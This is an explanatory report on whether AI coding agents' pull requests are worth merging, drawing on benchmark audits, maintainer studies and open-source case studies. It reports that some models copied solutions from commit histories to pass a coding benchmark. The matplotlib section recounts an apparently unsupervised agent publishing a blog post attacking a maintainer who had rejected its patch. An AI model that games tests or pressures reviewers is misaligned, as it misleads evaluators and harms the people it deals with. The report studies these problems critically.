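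The most recent study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), also tests whether better models get more of their work merged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June 2026 because of a US export control directive and returned on 1 July. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that checks patches with tests. The study used this interruption as a natural experiment because the developers had not chosen its timing.

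Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect of access = (users' merge rate with access − their rate without it) − (the other developers' change over the same periods)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that touched everyone, such as a holiday. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

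These figures do not fully support the claim in the paper's title. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched already had 94.5 per cent of their pull requests merged within seven days. For 83.8 per cent of those developers the rate was 100 per cent, so no model could have raised it. A better model might have saved them time or let them attempt harder work without changing the merge rate.

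Hua also counted merged pull requests per week, which has no such ceiling. Developers who switched to a newer model merged 2.4 per cent more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent. This count is better evidence against a large gain in output, but it still weights every pull request equally.

The merge rate is high because authors usually merged their own pull requests. They merged 95 per cent of the 2,019 examined more closely, and 90 per cent had no approval from any other account. About two-thirds of the pull requests from Fable 5 users before the model's release were in repositories that the authors owned. In such repositories, the merge rate mainly measures how often developers finish the work they start.

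This seems to conflict with the return to normal review that Agarwal's team observed. But the two studies cover different projects, and when developers check their own agent's work, that can count as a review without being an approval by another account. Neither study alone shows how developers across GitHub review agents' work in 2026.

### More code, but how many more releases?

In a company, many more people have an interest in how much the agents produce. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied a firm where 802 developers reached 2.09 times their earlier number of pull requests. The merge and revert rates stayed flat, which is some evidence that the company did not get its extra pull requests by accepting obviously worse code. (A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one.)

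The extra pull requests could still be worth less than the earlier ones. Developers revert changes that cause trouble, and trivial changes seldom do. If a team doubled its output by adding comments and reordering imports, its reviewers could merge the same share as before and never need to revert the additions. A team could also double its count by splitting each task into two pull requests.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests from open-source projects with 2,275 human ones. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human changes or less often, and most of the differences were insignificant. This is a reason to doubt that merged agent work is generally defective, but it doesn't show that the changes were necessary.

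Counting pull requests also exaggerates what an individual has achieved. In the first AIDev paper, one developer submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one in three years. Li's team found that agent changes altered the structure of the code less often, which suggests the two sets weren't equivalent.

One way to get closer to measuring value is to count releases, the versions a project publishes for people to use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. If both figures applied to the same project, it would have about 2.2 times as much activity per release as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

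Some of that activity may have gone into larger or better releases, and some may still have been waiting for review or testing. The rest may have been work no user needed. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since a project can publish a new version to correct a single line. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise correspondingly, so the extra releases don't appear to have attracted many more users.

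## Patches that pass the tests but are not ready to merge

Most developers in Hua's study merged their own agent's pull requests, so their decisions are weak evidence of what an independent reviewer would accept. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports the decisions of maintainers who had not asked for the patches and were not told whether a person or an agent had written them. The agents had written their patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 Python projects that grades each patch with tests from the original human fix.

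### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation generator Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. The four maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

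The maintainers read each patch as a pull request in a private copy of their project. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason. They had no automatic checks to consult, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR treats this figure as the highest rate that a good patch could expect, and divides by it:

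adjusted merge rate = agents' merge rate / human merge rate

A patch that failed the tests counted as refused. On average across the five models, the test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. The approximate averages in the first row follow from these two gaps.

| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge | The same, adjusted |
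|---|---|---|---|
| Agent patches | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

The maintainers would therefore merge about 39 per cent of the agent patches that passed the tests. METR itself reports that roughly half of these patches would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

The adjustment assumes that chance and personal taste count against agent and human patches equally. But the human patches were the versions that the projects finally merged, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems.

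Minor details don't seem to explain the gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch succeeded if the maintainer rated it at least 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable. About 85 per cent of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' success rate was again roughly half their pass rate on the tests.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their gaps could reflect either the project's standards or the individual reviewer's strictness.

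### Reasons for requesting changes

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the issue. With Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models fell short only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

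It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but the difference was only 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025, so the results don't cover models from 2026.

The gap matters to anyone deciding how large a task to delegate. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when maintainers judged success. Both figures are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

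The study's list of reasons a patch was not ready to merge did not include the change not being worth making. That reason was hardly needed, because the projects had already fixed all of these issues themselves. The study therefore tests how well agents do work that people have found worthwhile, but not whether agents could have chosen that work.

### An earlier study with stricter requirements

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had compared tests with human judgement on a smaller scale. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR's own researchers then read 15 of the resulting pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

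Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults in code quality. In one, the core functionality was still wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed on average for the tasks.

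One of the agent's patches shows why tests miss such faults. It adds a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji. The function adds one to a count that can't be negative and then checks whether the result is zero. It never is, so the check does no harm and no test can detect it, but a maintainer still has to read it and work out why it is there.

The two studies are not directly comparable. In the 2025 study, the agents had to supply tests, and the average human solution changed more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

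### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose the test for `spend` calls a function named `print_empty_notice` because the original developer chose that name. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so an agent that prints "no entries" from a function with another name would fail the test, although the user would be satisfied.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandons the benchmark it published in 2024 and recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. All the leading models it tested could also reproduce original human fixes, so a pass might reflect memory. Epoch AI, whose runs supplied METR's patches, now labels the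 benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page.

METR found less evidence of this problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Both findings can be right, because an overly strict test may still reject a patch that is wrong for another reason. METR also didn't choose the 31 patches at random. But even if the tests had rejected more valid patches, METR's gap would narrow without closing. If maintainers would have merged one in ten of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would be about 18 points instead of 24.

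SWE-bench Pro, the replacement benchmark, had similar faults. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, judged about 30 per cent of its tasks broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Some of the benchmark's tests require the exact names that the maintainers had given to parts of their code.

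If 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must be passing broken ones that make up at least a tenth of all tasks. It may have guessed the expected names or remembered the original code. The Decoder also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

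When a patch fails a test, either the patch or the test may be wrong. An agent that always trusts the test may rewrite a correct patch to pass a faulty test. If faulty tests supply the reward in training, a correct patch that fails them gets no reward.

### Existing code outside the diff

Even a perfect set of tests would miss some objections that reviewers raise. In the open-source project em, an agent edited one file and a reviewer wrote, "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent had not touched. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers point to existing code like this.

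Farrag's program picks out the files, functions and other items named in a review comment and looks them up in the repository as it stood before the pull request. It flags the comment if a named item is outside the files changed so far. The data cover 92,042 comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories with at least 100 stars, from December 2024 to September 2026.

The program flagged 6.5 per cent of these comments. When it looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, it found matches for 1.1 to 1.4 per cent, so coincidence explains only a small part of the result. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, the share flagged for the human ones was 4.3 per cent.

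This comparison makes agents look worse than they may be, because the program overlooks more of the references on human pull requests. The true share is approximately

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

where precision and recall have the same meaning as in the test of FaithDetector.

| | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 81.6% | 78.8% |
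| Recall | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Approximate true share | 8.9% | 8.7% |

The apparent difference almost disappears. The estimate is rough, since the uncertainty in recall alone means the figure for human pull requests could be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent. But the data give no good reason to think that reviewers point agents to existing code more often than they point people to it.

Reviewers commenting on an agent's pull request name outside code more often in larger repositories. The odds that a comment does so rise by 35 per cent (95 per cent interval 15 to 59) for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of the rise seems to occur between repositories with fewer than 300 code files and those with up to about 3,000. The estimates for larger repositories are too imprecise to show a trend.

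Farrag considers two explanations for the rise. A larger repository may contain more functions worth mentioning, or each contributor may know a smaller part of it. If agents had a particularly narrow view, the rise should be steeper for them than for people. Some of Farrag's analyses show a slightly steeper rise for agents and others do not, so the evidence that their view is particularly narrow is weak.

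A comment that names outside code isn't always a criticism. Language models, with some checks by people, judged that 68 per cent of the confirmed references on agent pull requests directed the contributor to the outside code, for example to use it or follow its pattern, and that the rest mentioned it in passing.

As these comments show, an agent rereading its own diff can check that a new function is correct and tidy, but not whether the project already has one for the same purpose. To find out, the agent has to search the rest of the repository, and it may not know what the existing function is called. In `spend`, the command for monthly totals might already have a function that prints "no entries". If the agent writes another, its patch would pass every test but leave the project with two messages to maintain.

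In the study, the odds that a reviewer's comment named outside code were 34 per cent higher when the repository had an instruction file for the agent in question, even though such a file can name the functions that contributors should reuse. The files may not be the cause, because projects that write them may also have more demanding reviewers.

### What changed between submission and merge

METR's agents could not respond to a request for changes, but in ordinary use someone can revise the patch or tell the agent to do so. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined this revision stage in 567 Claude Code pull requests from 157 open-source projects, opened between February and April 2025. It compared them with 567 human pull requests by the same developers in the same projects.

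Projects merged 83.8 per cent of the agent pull requests and 91.0 per cent of the human ones. Of the merged agent pull requests, 54.9 per cent contained only the original commit, and the other 45.1 per cent (214) had further changes before merging. The researchers sorted these changes by kind, and one pull request can include several kinds.

| Kind of revision | Share of the 214 | Example |
|---|---|---|
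| Bug fixes | 47.7% | Treating a failed file operation as a fatal error instead of a warning |
| Documentation | 29.0% | Removing installation advice that the change had made obsolete |
| Restructuring | 27.1% | Moving repeated start-up code into one shared module |
| Style | 23.4% | Deleting unused imports |
| Housekeeping | 21.0% | Raising the version number for a new release |
| Tests | 16.4% | Covering the detection of a graphics card |
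| New features | 15.4% | Allowing review comments that span several lines |
| Build settings | 14.0% | Updating a linter that did not work with a new version of Go |
| Automatic checks | 7.0% | Adding a script that keeps version numbers consistent |
| Speed | 1.4% | Ensuring that a fast data store did not return old data |

Bug fixes are the largest group, so the revisions were not merely cosmetic. Several other rows concern files that the task had made out of date. An agent can easily overlook these files if it considers only whether its own code runs.

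Watanabe and colleagues counted any pull request with later commits as revised, so the figure of 45.1 per cent includes cases where no reviewer found fault and the developer running the agent just kept working. They also couldn't see corrections that developers made before opening a pull request. Human pull requests were revised almost as often (41.5 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

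When developers did revise an agent's pull request, the later commits changed nearly as many lines as the original submission in the median case. Claude co-authored later commits in 88 of the 214 pull requests.

These results make METR's merge rates less discouraging, because many of the patches that maintainers rejected might have become acceptable after another round of work. Somebody would still have had to spend time finding the faults, and a maintainer can't know beforehand which patches will need more work.

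Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting a project's style rules and design principles in CLAUDE.md and giving the agent small, self-contained tasks. Of the merged agent pull requests they classified, 39.9 per cent served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 per cent of the human ones. They did not test whether either recommendation reduces the number of revisions.

### Automated reviewers

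A project short of reviewers can have another model read the pull request first. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues, which found that comments from AI review tools on human-written code led to changes less often than comments from people. The tools' comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained code and came after someone had asked for a review. The same was true of comments from tools that examine one hunk (a single block of changed lines) at a time.

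Despite that last result, a narrow view doesn't necessarily produce the best review. A comment about one block is easy to act on, but a tool given only that block can't detect that the project already has a function like `rootedParentOf`. Farrag suggests giving tools a list of items that a project's reviewers often mention, or a check that flags new functions resembling existing ones. A person would need to read the list, because the program can't distinguish advice from a passing mention.

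Counting the changes that follow a comment is also a poor way to measure whether these tools recognise unnecessary work. If a tool correctly advised a maintainer to close a pull request, no edit would follow, and the comment would look like a failure. A better test would include pull requests for bugs that someone had already fixed, as ImpasseBench did for coding agents, and count how often the reviewing tool recommended closing them. It would also have to include pull requests with necessary fixes, because otherwise a tool that recommended closing everything would get a perfect score.

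## Apache DataFusion: a project that rationed its review

Apache DataFusion is an open-source query engine, a library that other programs use to search and analyse data. In early 2026 more than 100 people contributed to each release and the main repository gained 7.8 commits a day, according to a report published by the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project. Later that year, coding agents began producing changes for it faster than the maintainers could read them. Andrew Lamb, one of the maintainers, wrote two posts about how they responded.

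### From 300 open pull requests to 500

Lamb (2026) writes in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. On 3 September one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, which would take a maintainer six hours to review at half an hour each. Several accounts submitted pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 pull requests.

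Lamb can't see the prompts behind these submissions, but he infers from their volume that most came from short prompts with little or no human review. He thinks most of the submitters mean well, and gives "find and fix bugs in open source projects" as an example of a harmless-looking prompt. Given that prompt, the agent has to choose the project and the bug, and no user of the software has said that the bug matters.

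Before coding agents, a newcomer had to learn DataFusion, Rust and the project's procedures to submit anything. Lamb took this effort as a sign of commitment and felt he owed the author a review in return. A pull request no longer proves that anyone made that effort, but it still takes just as long to read.

The reviews also took time from other work. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) says he often took weeks to reply to long-standing contributors. Two large projects also progressed more slowly than he wanted, one on the order in which the engine combines tables and the other on skipping irrelevant data while reading files. He blames part of the delay on his habit of starting too many things at once.

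### Correct code that solves the wrong problem

Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is correct but not useful, and he describes three kinds. The `spend` program can illustrate each.

| Kind of change | An example in `spend` |
|---|---|
| Solves the wrong problem | A user needs separate totals for two currencies, and the agent adds a currency symbol to the existing total |
| Solves a problem nobody has | The agent makes the program handle files with a billion expenses, although no user has more than a few thousand |
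| Treats a symptom | The agent hides the error message when the file is empty, so the report is blank |

All three changes could pass the tests. Lamb's main complaint is a lack of value, which studies of refused pull requests across GitHub seldom record as the reason for refusal. He adds that people make the same mistakes in code they write themselves, so volume is part of the problem.

DataFusion had a damaging example of the third kind in its handling of subqueries (queries inside other queries). Several authors submitted patches that each added a special case for a new query, and each patch led to more bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and began designing a general solution. An agent given one failing query can fix it without learning that the last few such fixes caused new bugs.

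### What DataFusion changed

The maintainers responded with several changes, which had different effects on the queue.

| Change | What Lamb reports |
|---|---|
| At most three open pull requests for anyone without write access, not counting drafts | Contributors have to choose and explain their priorities |
| No pull requests from fully autonomous agents | Maintainers close unsupervised work sooner |
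| Closing pull requests whose authors don't answer, or answer with unedited agent output | Maintainers close far more of them, but he gives no count |
| Running tests on contributors' own GitHub accounts | The wait for tests fell from over seven hours on some days to minutes |
| Requesting changes more often before a merge | Shorter and clearer code in his examples |

The limit uses a setting that GitHub introduced in June 2026. A contributor who reaches the limit has to close a pull request or wait for a merge before opening another. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, according to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The user therefore has to decide which of the agent's changes most deserve a reviewer's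 time.

The limit applies to each person, so the total can still grow with the number of contributors. Two hundred newcomers with three pull requests each could add 600 to the queue. The limit also applies to each repository separately, and GitHub acknowledges that it doesn't stop an account from spreading its pull requests over hundreds of projects.

The limit may also conflict with the advice in Apache DataFusion's *Contributor Guide* to split changes of more than 500 lines, because reviewers struggle to find uninterrupted time for them. Someone who splits a large change into five parts can submit only three at once. The guide suggests a large draft to show how the parts fit together, and drafts don't count towards the limit.

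The project also uses drafts to set aside stalled work. After 14 days without activity, a program turns a pull request into a draft if it has failing checks, conflicts with other changes or an unanswered request for changes. If nothing more happens, the pull request becomes "stale" after another 60 days and closes a week later. An abandoned pull request can therefore remain open for 81 days, although reviewers can ignore it for most of that time.

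Moving the tests had the clearest effect, but it saved computing time rather than reviewers' time. The project still runs the full set of tests before it merges a change.

Reviewers who request changes more often spend more time on review at first. In one case, Lamb asked an author to read the agent's long comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the submission shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another submission began with more than 1,200 changed lines, and after several revisions the maintainers merged a 191-line version that clearly showed how the program's behaviour would change. Lamb chose these cases as successes, so they don't show how much a typical request achieves. He began checking already approved pull requests, because some maintainers seemed to be relying entirely on a coding agent's review.

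The limit had been in place since at least mid-October, but on 1 December the number of open pull requests was still climbing, and Lamb didn't expect that to change. The total doesn't show whether the rules failed, because GitHub counts drafts as open and the queue might have grown faster without the rules. The maintainers also introduced several changes within a few months, so the total doesn't show what each one achieved.

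### Hours of review per useful change

The size of the queue says little about what a project gets for its reviewers' time. Suppose it receives 100 pull requests, reviewers spend half an hour on each, and 20 are worth merging. The reviews take 50 hours, or 2.5 hours for each useful change. In general,

cost per useful change = t / p

where t is the average review time and p is the share of pull requests worth merging. With t = 0.5 hours and p = 0.2, the cost is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 hours.

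The formula doesn't include the number of pull requests. If submissions double and the share of useful ones stays the same, reviewers spend the same time per useful change but twice as much time overall. A team with only 25 hours for review would leave half of the original 100 pull requests unread. If it chose which ones to read at random, about ten of the unread ones would be useful.

Different rules change different parts of this calculation. The numbers below are invented, and the result depends on what each rule keeps out.

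| Rule | Pull requests received | Hours spent | Useful changes | Hours per useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Reviewers close 40 poor ones after five minutes each | 100 | 33.3 | 20 | 1.7 |
| A limit keeps out 40 at random | 60 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| A limit makes contributors hold back 40 poor ones | 60 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Maintainers spend five minutes on each of 100 issues and turn away 50 poor ideas | 50 | 33.3 | 20 | 1.7 |
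| Contributors must show that they need the change in real use | 30 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |

In this example, a submission limit always reduces the total review work, but it reduces the review time per useful change only if contributors hold back their weaker submissions. If an agent can't tell which of its 12 patches matters most, the project would get no more useful changes per hour of review than it did without the limit.

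Requiring an issue helps if a maintainer reads it and rejects bad ideas before anyone writes code. Here, the maintainer spends 8.3 hours reading issues but saves 25 hours of reviewing code. If nobody judges the issues, the rule only makes every submission longer.

Requiring proof of real use, such as a query that fails in the contributor's own system, takes the least review effort per change, but the project loses five useful changes from people who couldn't provide it. Lamb applies a milder version by reading users' pull requests first, because users know which changes would help and have a reason to keep working until the code is right. He then favours previous contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a history elsewhere. Bloomberg's Pomona, by contrast, ranked changes partly by how easy they were to review.

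DataFusion asks for more direct evidence, in the form of benchmark results, for changes meant to make it faster. The project says the gain should be noticeable in real use and larger than the normal variation between measurements. The maintainers then decide whether the gain justifies more complicated code.

### tldraw and the issues its own agent wrote

In January 2026 tldraw, which makes software for drawing on a digital canvas, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!*, its chief executive, Ruiz (2026), says that many of these pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and that his team had begun merging some. But the contributors ignored the project's template, abandoned large changes, and had opened dozens of pull requests in other repositories. When he tried to improve a few with his own agent, he thought it would have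 been easier to write them himself.

Ruiz's case also shows how requiring an issue for each patch can fail. He had a script that used Claude to turn a hurried note about a bug into a complete issue with an analysis of the cause. When the note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Other people's agents then submitted patches for these bugs, each properly linked to its issue. His earlier notes, such as "fix bug in sidebar", had looked too poor for anyone to act on, but the generated issues looked professional.

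Nobody had checked whether the issue made sense. Ruiz would have done so before starting work on it, but an outsider couldn't easily tell his serious reports from his rough notes. The contributors' agents could at least have tried to reproduce the bug. Many agents in ImpasseBench ran such a check and still edited correct code, so the check alone might not have prevented the patches.

Ruiz concludes that outside code may now have negative value, because his team can produce code itself and has the context to judge it. His example of why context matters is his own first contribution to Excalidraw, another drawing program. He submitted code for new arrowheads, and the maintainers closed it and asked him to discuss the idea first. The hard part was deciding how users would choose different arrowheads for the two ends of a line. After several rounds of design, he wrote a new version and the maintainers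 merged it. He says that with today's agents he would have made more prototypes, but the discussion would still have been necessary.

The arrowheads example also gives a reason not to close a project completely. Ruiz stayed with the problem because he needed the feature, and he joined the discussion by submitting code. tldraw still accepts bug reports and ideas, so users can contribute context without code. But some people may discover what they know about a problem only by trying to solve it.

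Ruiz described the closure as necessary at least until GitHub gave maintainers better controls. GitHub has since added settings that restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off (GitHub, *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*). Flue, a framework for building agents, has a less abrupt way of handling outside work. According to MacManus (2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*), it closes each outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the maintainers can keep the idea without taking the code.

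### Agents that work for the maintainers

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, kept accepting outside contributions to its AI SDK, a set of tools for building AI applications, and used its own agents to work on the backlog. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes separate agents that classify issues, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. A team member approves every merge.

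In one case, a user asked for a way to exclude chosen websites from an AI model's web searches. An agent wrote a small program that failed because the feature was missing, then drafted a specification. A second agent wrote the code and tested it in a live search with Wikipedia blocked. A third reviewed the change, and Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging it. The evidence that somebody wanted the feature was the user's request, since the failed program showed only that it didn't exist.

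After about four weeks, the agents were writing 25 to 35 per cent of the pull requests merged each week. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844 by early August, and the agents accounted for more than 75 per cent of issue closures in July. Vercel sells the services these agents run on. The post gives no later figure for the 800 pull requests, includes no measure of reviewers' time, and doesn't separate issues the agents fixed from those they closed for other reasons.

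In a video quoted in MacManus's article, Grammel explained why he would trust Vercel's agents more than a contributor's. His team knows the prompts and has seen how often each agent fixes a certain kind of bug. When an agent fails, the team can correct its instructions or add a test for the next run. A maintainer who reviews the work of a stranger's agent learns little that will help in judging the next stranger's submission. MacManus reports that the web framework Astro has adopted a similar system, in which the person who reported a bug checks the agent's fix before a maintainer looks at it.

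Andrew Lamb had made a related argument on a mailing list in January 2026. He said that if a contributor doesn't understand the generated code, reviewers work faster by using the AI tools themselves, and the contributor learns nothing from the exchange. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephone software project, cites DataFusion's explanation and suggests that such contributors research and report the problem instead.

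### Disclosure and a responsible person

Most projects with written rules about AI allow its use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched 1,000 of the most popular GitHub repositories and found AI rules for contributors in 118.

| What the rules say | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|
| AI is welcome | 51% |
| AI is permitted | 27% |
| AI is discouraged | 22% |
| Contributors must disclose its use | 51% |
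| A person must supervise or understand the work | 74% |

The first three rows are mutually exclusive, and the last two can apply to any of them. A reviewer can learn from disclosure how the author made a change, but not whether the project needs it. Under some rules, the author also decides whether the AI's part was "significant" or "meaningful" enough to mention.

Making a person responsible for an agent's contribution can help establish whether it is valuable, depending on what that person must do. DataFusion's first policy required authors to understand the core ideas of a change and defend them during review, but someone can fully understand a function that no user needs. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* goes further and says contributors should be confident that a review is a good use of "scarce maintainer time". However, a newcomer may know little more than the agent about what else is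 waiting for review.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, describes a February 2026 dispute involving an AI agent that no person seemed to be supervising. The project required a person who could demonstrate an understanding of any new code. An account named crabby-rathbun nevertheless submitted a patch for a minor speed improvement, under an issue labeled "Good first issue".

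PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and told him to judge the code instead of its author. The agent later apologised. Willison (2026) cautions that a person could have prompted the attack, and notes that the agent's anonymous operator eventually contacted Shambaugh.

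The demand to judge only the code leaves out part of the reason for such an issue. Projects use this label for small tasks that teach newcomers how to contribute. If an agent takes the task, the library may become slightly faster, but a newcomer loses the practice and the project loses a chance to train a future reviewer, so even a faultless patch could have been the wrong contribution. An agent looking for easy tasks is likely to choose issues with this label unless someone has told it what the label is for.

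### Better fixes at SwiftTerm, better reports at curl

De Icaza (2026), who maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for displaying a command line inside an application, has seen AI contributions improve rather than decline. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, he estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. At first, the AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of the project patched symptoms. In one copy, someone had apparently used an agent to try to fix every open issue, and none of the results were worth merging. Over the past year, he says, most of the fixes have been close to the right solution.

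De Icaza treats each pull request as evidence that a user had a real problem, and finds this a better guide than his own list of ideas. Lamb would probably agree about pull requests from users. SwiftTerm seems to receive mostly that kind, while DataFusion also attracts accounts that submit to dozens of projects. Who submits may explain the two men's different experiences better than differences in code quality, though neither counted how many submissions came from users.

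Before reading a patch closely, de Icaza has two AI tools review it. They find design faults and unexpected side effects that would take him hours to trace, and he uses their comments to guide the author or finish the work himself. He pays for the tools and still decides what to merge. The AI reviews lower t in the formula, and p is presumably higher because his contributors have real problems to solve.

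The networking tool curl is another encouraging case, though it involves security reports rather than pull requests. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said worthless AI-generated reports were overwhelming the project. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, these had stopped by April 2026, and he was receiving more and more "really good security reports", almost all written with AI.

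Better models may be one reason. But in January 2026 Stenberg had also ended a programme that paid for reports of flaws, as *AI's hidden tax on open source maintainers* (2026) recounts. That may have improved the queue by giving people less reason to submit reports they hadn't checked. The timing doesn't show whether one change or both made the difference.

### What 234 people estimated

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers and published the results in October 2026. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that respondents estimated that 25 per cent of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, or 31 per cent in projects with more than 50 contributors. These figures are impressions, since nobody inspected the pull requests. The category is also uncertain, because Help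 Net Security describes it as "low quality or AI-generated", which could include good code written with AI.

The estimate is much lower than the 80 per cent of submissions that weren't worth merging in the invented example above. If the other 69 per cent in large projects were all useful and each review took half an hour, reviewers would spend about 43 minutes for each useful change. The real time is probably longer, because some human-written changes aren't worth merging either. DataFusion's share of poor submissions may also be higher than average, but Lamb doesn't give a figure.

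Other answers are consistent with his account. Among maintainers of large projects, 64 per cent said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main concern. Respondents estimated that AI had cut the time spent writing code by 52 per cent but the time spent discussing proposals by only 19 per cent (@IT, 2026, in Japanese). This fits Ruiz's view that, with agents, writing code takes less effort than agreeing on what to build.

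In the survey, 45 per cent of projects had a policy on AI (35 per cent allowed it and 10 per cent banned it), compared with 12 per cent in Hora and Robbes's search. Hora and Robbes looked only for rules in certain files of very popular repositories, while the survey's respondents answered from what they knew about their projects. People with strong views on the subject may also have been more willing to answer.

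### What newcomers and users lose

Lamb used to give new contributors priority because the project needed more people who could write code, and because teaching them was an investment in its future. He now puts them behind users and contributors with a track record, and admits that this is circular, since newcomers need reviews to build the record that would get them reviews. He is confident that motivated people will find a way around this. He also thinks AI tools now teach programming better than an overworked maintainer can, but those tools can't give a newcomer a history of merged work in DataFusion.

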